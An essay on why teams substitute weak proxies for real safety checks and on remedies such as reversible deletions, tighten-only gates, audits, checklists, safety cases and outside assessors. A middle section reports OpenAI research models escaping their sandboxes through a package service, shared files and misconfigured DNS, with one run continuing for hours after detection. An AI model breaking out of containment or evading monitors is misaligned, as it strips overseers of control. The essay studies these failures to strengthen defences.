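After an accident, the missing check looks obvious. In June 2024, a CrowdStrike engineer who listed everything the tests had never covered would have found the 21st field, but probably also many gaps that never caused trouble. It is fairer to ask whether the engineers had reason at the time to think their evidence covered the new case than to judge them as if they had known which gap would matter. They had no such reason for a rule that used a field for the first time, and they could have discovered that without knowing the outcome.

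Selection bias is a more serious problem, because people investigate failures but rarely successes. Suppose teams rely on an untested proxy in 60% of 1,000 rushed releases and 40% of 1,000 unhurried ones, and that 5% of releases with such a proxy cause harm, compared with 1% of the rest. Of the 60 harmful releases, 50 would involve a proxy. Someone who studied only those 60 would find a proxy in 83% of them and might conclude that proxies nearly always lead to disaster, even though 95% of the releases that used one did no harm.

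The effect of deadlines would be even harder to see. In the same invented example, rushed teams were 50% more likely than other teams to use a proxy, but they account for only 34 of the 60 failures. A collection of case studies could easily miss a difference that small, or find one by chance.

Engineers may also adopt proxies when nobody is rushing them. There is no evidence of a deadline behind the hidden price fields, the Next.js header or OpenAI's decision to trust user ratings in April 2025. Cost, habit, commercial interest and ignorance could explain all three. An extra month wouldn't help a programmer who wrongly believes buyers can't edit a hidden field, unless somebody used the time to test the form.

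A deadline can even lead to better checks, as the UK's date for protecting children online did. Time pressure favors building a working check if the law or a manager requires one by a certain date, but if only the product has to be ready, the check competes with all the other work for engineers' time.

There are almost no direct experiments on AI builders. The laboratory studies mostly used students or simple choices, and the software review covers ordinary programming from before current AI systems. In the closest experiments on a security task, programmers were asked to store passwords, and the results are more informative about remedies than about deadlines.

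An AI company could run a better test on its own staff. It could plant known faults in several versions of a model, randomly give half of its review teams two days and the other half two weeks, and count how many faults each team found. It should also record the evidence each team used to approve a version. If the rushed teams missed more faults but relied on the same kinds of evidence, the cause would be less testing. If they approved more versions based on old scores or a supplier's report, the deadline would have led them to substitute that evidence for their own testing.

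## What prevents substitution, and what it costs

Remedies are stronger the less they depend on someone taking care at the right moment. Teams in a hurry tend to choose weak ones such as reminders, because they can write a reminder in an afternoon but may need months to rebuild a system. No single study appears to have compared the remedies, so any ranking rests on how each one works and on separate evidence of uneven quality. Extra time alone doesn't rank high, because in Austin's model more slack can lead to more shortcuts.

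### Removing the need for a judgment

A gate that checks whether a command could destroy something valuable will sometimes be wrong. A mistake does little harm if the command can't reach anything valuable or can be undone. Engineers can arrange this by running the agent in a sandbox, limiting its account to one folder, or making its actions reversible.

Making a deletion reversible is often cheap. Suppose the agent's delete command moves files to a holding folder, and a separate program removes them after 30 days. If the agent deletes 50 gigabytes a day, the folder levels off at 1,500 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs $30 a month, and someone can undo a mistaken deletion in a few minutes. This works only if the agent doesn't have permission to empty the folder. Otherwise, someone still has to judge whether its deletions are safe. A holding folder also doesn't help with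 an email or a payment, and it may conflict with a promise to erase a customer's data promptly.

The main drawback of narrow permissions is the tedium of handling repeated requests. An agent limited to one folder will need another next week, and a busy engineer may give it access to the whole disk to avoid being asked again.

Sandboxes are harder to build than they look. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that during cybersecurity tests its models got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how they got out in July. The models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They also wrote files to the service,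 which let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. In September, a research model found another route through misconfigured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses.

Both routes ran through services that ordinary work needs. A sandbox with no connections would be safer, but an agent that can't install a package or look anything up is much less useful. Engineers can therefore come to treat "it runs in a sandbox" as a proxy for "it can't do harm", unless somebody regularly tries to break out. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An ordinary company's coding agent is usually less capable than these research models and has no instructions to practice hacking, so a sandbox should contain it much more reliably. Neither account documents a deadline as a cause of the openings.

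### Letting weak signals only tighten the gate

A weak signal can still help if it can only make a gate stricter. An agent about to delete files could follow this rule, which extends the sensible half of the evil-bit scheme:

1. Ask the user by default.
2. Delete without asking only if the host's own log shows that the agent created every file during this session, or the backup system confirms that it holds a current copy of each one.
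3. If the log or the backup system doesn't answer, count that as a no.
4. If any weak signal gives a warning, ask the user even if step 2 would allow the deletion.
5. If the weak signals give no warning, change nothing.

Weak signals include the tool's label, the model's confidence and a denylist. The log and the backup system are authoritative only if the agent can't write to them.

| Files to delete | Log or backup system | Weak signals | Result |
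|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files from this session | The log confirms the agent made them | No warning | Delete |
| Temporary files from this session | The log confirms the agent made them | The command matches the denylist | Ask |
| A folder of customer records | No current backup | Label says "safe", model is 99% confident | Ask |
| Last year's photographs | The backup system doesn't answer | Label says "safe" | Ask |

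In the third row, a gate that trusted the label or the score would have deleted the customer records.

The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let 0 stand for deleting, 1 for asking and 2 for refusing. If *A* is the result that the authoritative signals call for, and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the results that the weak signals call for, then

decision = max(*A*, *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ).

An attacker who forges a weak signal can reduce it to 0, but the decision can't fall below *A*. Forging the signal therefore gains the attacker no more than removing it would. An honest mistake in a label can't cause a deletion either.

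An agent that asks the user whenever any weak signal gives a warning will ask more questions. If each of five signals wrongly flags about 2% of harmless deletions, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of harmless deletions will trigger at least one warning. Out of 1,000 harmless deletions that the agent could otherwise have made on its own, it would now ask about 96. Users who approve by reflex will approve these too, and may pay less attention to the rest. In the modelled MCP hosts, following the cautious defaults meant a question for 82.6% of harmless tools. A team should therefore drop any weak signal whose warnings are almost never right.

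Outsiders can also exploit a tighten-only signal by triggering it on purpose. Somebody could fill a web page with forbidden commands so that an agent reading it stops to ask about everything. That is a nuisance, but much less harmful than losing a database. A more likely failure is that an engineer, tired of the prompts, adds an exception for cases in which all five signals look reassuring. That would remove the protection, because the weak signals could then permit a deletion.

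### Auditing what the gate let through

Engineering can't remove the need for some judgments, such as whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. If a team has to use a proxy for such a judgment, it needs to know how often the proxy is wrong. The team can have people who know the subject judge a random sample of the cases the proxy let through, without seeing the proxy's scores.

As with the 300 contracts in the VA example, if none of 300 checked cases is harmful, the true share of harmful cases could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the sample size. Up to about 100 in every 10,000 cases that the gate passed could therefore be harmful.

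The audit covers only cases that the gate passed, so this limit isn't a miss rate. Suppose the gate stopped 150 harmful cases for every 10,000 cases it passed. If 100 of those 10,000 were also harmful, the gate missed 100 of 250 harmful cases, or 40%. To show that the miss rate is below 10%, the team would need evidence that no more than about 17 of the 10,000 are harmful, which takes about 1,800 reviews that find no harmful cases. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours and 1,800 take 150 hours.

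A team can learn more from the same hours of review by sampling where harm is likely. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 passed commands could change or send anything. A random sample of 300 from the whole set would include about 30 of these, and if all 30 were clean, the share of harmful commands among the 1,000 could still be as high as roughly 10%, or 100 commands. If the team instead drew all 300 from the risky group and found no harm, that upper limit would fall to about 1%, or 10 commands. The other 9,000 would then need another safeguard, preferably an account without permission to change or send anything. If the team sorts commands by label alone, the audit will miss risky commands that are mislabeled as harmless.

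The arithmetic also assumes that the auditors recognize every harmful case they see. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the limit after a clean sample of 300 becomes 3 / (300 × *s*). It rises to 1.25% if they catch 80%, and to more than 7% if they do no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The team can measure *s* by mixing in cases it already knows are harmful.

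A deadline also tempts a team to draw a new sample when the first one contains something awkward. If 1% of passed cases are harmful, a single sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. A team that draws five such samples has a 22% chance of getting at least one with no harmful cases, and may present only that one at the release meeting. Deciding the sample size beforehand and reporting every sample prevents this without adding work.

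### Writing the proxy down

Before a team accepts a weak proxy, it can record what it is accepting. This invented record covers a coding agent whose commands a classifier checks:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Gate | May the agent run this command without asking? |
| Target judgment | Can this command destroy or disclose data that someone needs? |
| Proxy signal | The classifier gives the command a safety score of at least 99% |
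| Who can influence it | Anyone whose text the agent reads, including strangers on the web |
| Known gap | No harmful command in 300 audited, so up to about 1% may be harmful; none of the 300 involved the live database |
| If no score arrives | Ask the user |
| Owner | The head of the platform team, by name |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or its tools change |
| After expiry | Ask about every command |

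Filling this in takes perhaps an hour once somebody has done the audit. The most useful entry is the gap about the live database, because the team can make a change the same day to address it. The agent should ask about any command that touches that database until someone has tested such commands.

Without the last entry, an expired record would be one more overdue task, and the gate would keep running as before. The entry means that users face extra questions once the record expires, and their complaints will give the owner a reason to repeat the audit. A team could extend the date without repeating the audit, but a named person would have to do so openly.

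Nobody seems to have tested whether teams that keep such records cause less harm, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. Companies probably avoid them partly because a document that admits a gap may end up in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer may advise the team to describe the gap so vaguely that nobody can act on it.

### Asking for safety explicitly

Many products lack a safety check because nobody asked for one. The security researcher Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues studied this with a routine task, storing users' passwords. A careful programmer has the program add random data, called a *salt*, to each password and put the result through a *hash function*, which turns it into a string that is hard to reverse. The program stores this string instead of the password. Because of the salt, two people with the same password get different strings, so a thief who steals the database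 has to attack each password separately.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* reported a first experiment with 20 computer science students, and a second followed in 2018. None of the students stored passwords securely without being explicitly told to. When the researchers asked why, many said they would have stored them securely for a real company.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. Posing as a client building a social networking site, they hired 43 freelance developers online who didn't know they were in a study (The Register, 2019). They asked only about half of them to store passwords securely. Eighteen developers first delivered code that stored passwords as plain text, and 15 of those had not been asked for secure storage. The researchers then asked all 18 to add protection.

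Asking helped, but it didn't produce good security. In the final versions, eight developers had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a second. Sophos News (2019) reports that only 15 of the 43 used a salt, and that the researchers found 16 cases of code copied from the internet. A Base64 string looks scrambled, so a client who glanced at the database might well have taken that as a sign that a thief couldn't read the data.

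A better request includes a test. The client could have asked for two accounts with the same password and checked that the stored strings differed. This takes a minute and reveals a missing salt, though it doesn't show that the hash function is good. Similarly, "the agent must never delete a file it didn't create" is much easier to check than "the agent must be safe".

The experiments didn't vary the deadline, so they can't show whether rushed developers need more prompting. AI agents seem to benefit from explicit requests too, since the written safety specification considerably improved the sepsis programs in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues. Asking takes almost no effort, but somebody has to know what to ask for, and a client who has never heard of a password salt won't think to request the test.

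### Making people pause

Experts can forget things they know well, and a *checklist* makes them stop and check. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and any allergies.

In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, with 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* gives these as reductions of 47% and 36%, but adds that hospitals have sometimes had trouble using the checklist. The trial had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so part of the gain could have come from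 other improvements at the same time or from staff knowing that researchers were watching.

David Urbach and colleagues tested the checklist on a much larger scale in 2014, using records of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a small rise, but not with the near-halving in the 2009 trial.

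Patients in Ontario were already at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. In a commentary on the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they completed it, and they reported doing so almost every time. If a team ticks all 19 boxes while the surgeon is already washing his hands, the hospital reports the same figure as if everyone had stopped and talked.

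Other results vary just as much. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the checklist. In one US study of 6,935 operations, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall mortality hardly changed. In Scotland, where the checklist was part of a national safety program, it was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths among patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend over those years, so general improvements in hospital care probably don't fully explain the reduction. But the program included much more than a checklist, which may be why deaths fell.

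A pause before an AI release should help for the same reason, if people use it to look for something that could change the decision. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a different kind of pause. He pledged that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). One purpose is to give human researchers more time to study the new model.

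Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more that he discusses in the same post. In the earlier example of a dangerous behavior that appears once in 500 attempts, the chance of missing it is about 14% after 14 days of testing and well under 0.1% after 60. Two weeks is enough to find common faults but not rare ones, and the delay doesn't help at all if the testers are busy with something else. The pledge applies to the company's own research, so it doesn't guarantee any delay before a public release.

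### Giving someone else the power to stop a release

A person responsible for a launch date feels the effects of a delay at once but may bear only a small part of the harm from a bad release. In the earlier example, where a harmful release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, a company should go ahead only if the chance of serious harm is below about 5%. Even an honest and careful manager who bears all the consequences of a delay, but only a twentieth of the harm from a bad release, would go ahead at any chance below 50%.

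Companies can correct for this by giving the decision to somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release date. That person may then be too cautious. A safety officer who answers for all of the harm but feels only a twentieth of the cost of delay would stop a release over a 1 in 400 chance of harm. Companies should therefore also hold the officer accountable for delays that turn out to be needless, though less severely than for harm that got through.

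The right to advise against a launch is much weaker than the power to stop it. Engineers advised against launching Challenger, and managers overruled them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw their decisions. Unless the board stepped in, the people who set the launch dates also made the final decision on safeguards.

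Anyone with the power to stop also needs a fast way to use it. When the research model reached the internet on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that, according to 日本時事新聞, halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, frontier models' output stops too. The 35 seconds come from saved permission checks, the same shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate them.

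Stopping to deal with a safety problem delays development. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a month earlier the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, without giving a restart date. Its chief scientist spoke at the time of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, which is evidence of pressure but not of a particular deadline. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept a delay after something has gone wrong, but it is harder to accept one because a reviewer suspects that something might go wrong.

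### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power already rely on safety cases. The company has to show that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, so a lack of evidence is a reason not to proceed. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to a whole project.

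In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody has seen before.

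OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and described the release process. A model now passes through three stages: research in isolation, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a review must assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

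The middle stage, when staff use the model, deserves a strict review because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. One test replays records of real programming work to see how the new model behaves. These cases resemble what the model will do in use, so the test is closer to the target judgment than a set of artificial questions. The review goes further than OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behavior problems block a launch, because a model can now fail before employees start using it.

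OpenAI has shown that its monitoring can detect at least one escape, but there is much less public evidence about the reviews. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how often they stopped a model the company wanted to move forward and how many serious faults they missed. The current version of the process is a few weeks old, so good figures probably don't exist yet.

Engineers in older industries have made similar substitutions. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed dangers that the safety case should have identified. People who set out to prove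 that a system is safe can easily slip into searching for supporting evidence, especially when they want to finish.

### Outside assessors and the White House dates

Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's assumptions. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether any have tried to do so in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have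 missed.

Apollo plans two public reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

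These terms are better than those of most audits, but they don't provide an authoritative signal, because the company being examined controls part of the evidence. An employee's statement may be the only evidence that the team skipped a test. The right to report a refusal helps, since readers can at least see that something is missing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements don't meet that pledge, though he welcomes the program and the choice of partners. He also points out that Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

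A wider program of audits has only just begun. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced some that it had agreed with the companies.

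| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

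According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". This target is sensible, because OpenAI's two escapes this year were failures of this sort.

This deadline is on the record and applies to the safety work rather than to a product. As with Britain's date for age checks, it may speed up the work. But a company can meet the first date by signing a contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and that the pledges remain voluntary. The companies also choose their own auditors, as Delve's customers did. With 28 days between the announcement and the end of December, a company without an auditor may prefer one who is available quickly and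 asks for little access. That is only a presumption, and none of the dates had arrived by 6 December, so there are no results to judge.

### When a remedy becomes the next proxy

Ontario's hospitals reported on completed checklists, the Nimrod had a finished safety case, and a board may soon learn that its company has hired an auditor. Each of these facts is easy to verify but is weak evidence that anybody looked hard for a problem. The more a remedy consists of a document, the more easily it becomes a proxy of this kind. A holding folder for deleted files works even if nobody believes in it, but a written record works only if someone reads it and is willing to act.

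The remedies also take up the same people's time. An engineer who spends 25 hours on an audit can't spend those hours narrowing the agent's permissions, which might have made the audit unnecessary. A small team should probably start with reversible actions and narrow permissions, then audit the few decisions that remain. Long release reviews make more sense for a company whose mistakes can affect millions of people.

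Refusals can also do harm, and the people harmed often don't complain. A developer whose agent stops too often will switch off the checks, as developers did from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. A patient who gets no answer from a health chatbot may go without one. A team that counts only the harm it prevented will keep making its checks stricter. The VA tool's makers made the opposite mistake by counting only missed savings, which led them to keep loosening their checks.

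A company could test whether a review still works by planting faults of known severity in some of the versions it sends, without telling the reviewers which. If a review passes 40 releases in a row, the count alone doesn't show whether all 40 were sound or the reviewers have stopped looking. If the reviewers also caught nine of ten planted faults, the record is much stronger evidence that the releases were sound. The company would have to keep the planted versions away from users and out of the launch schedule, and it should tell the reviewers in advance that some of what they see will be faulty.
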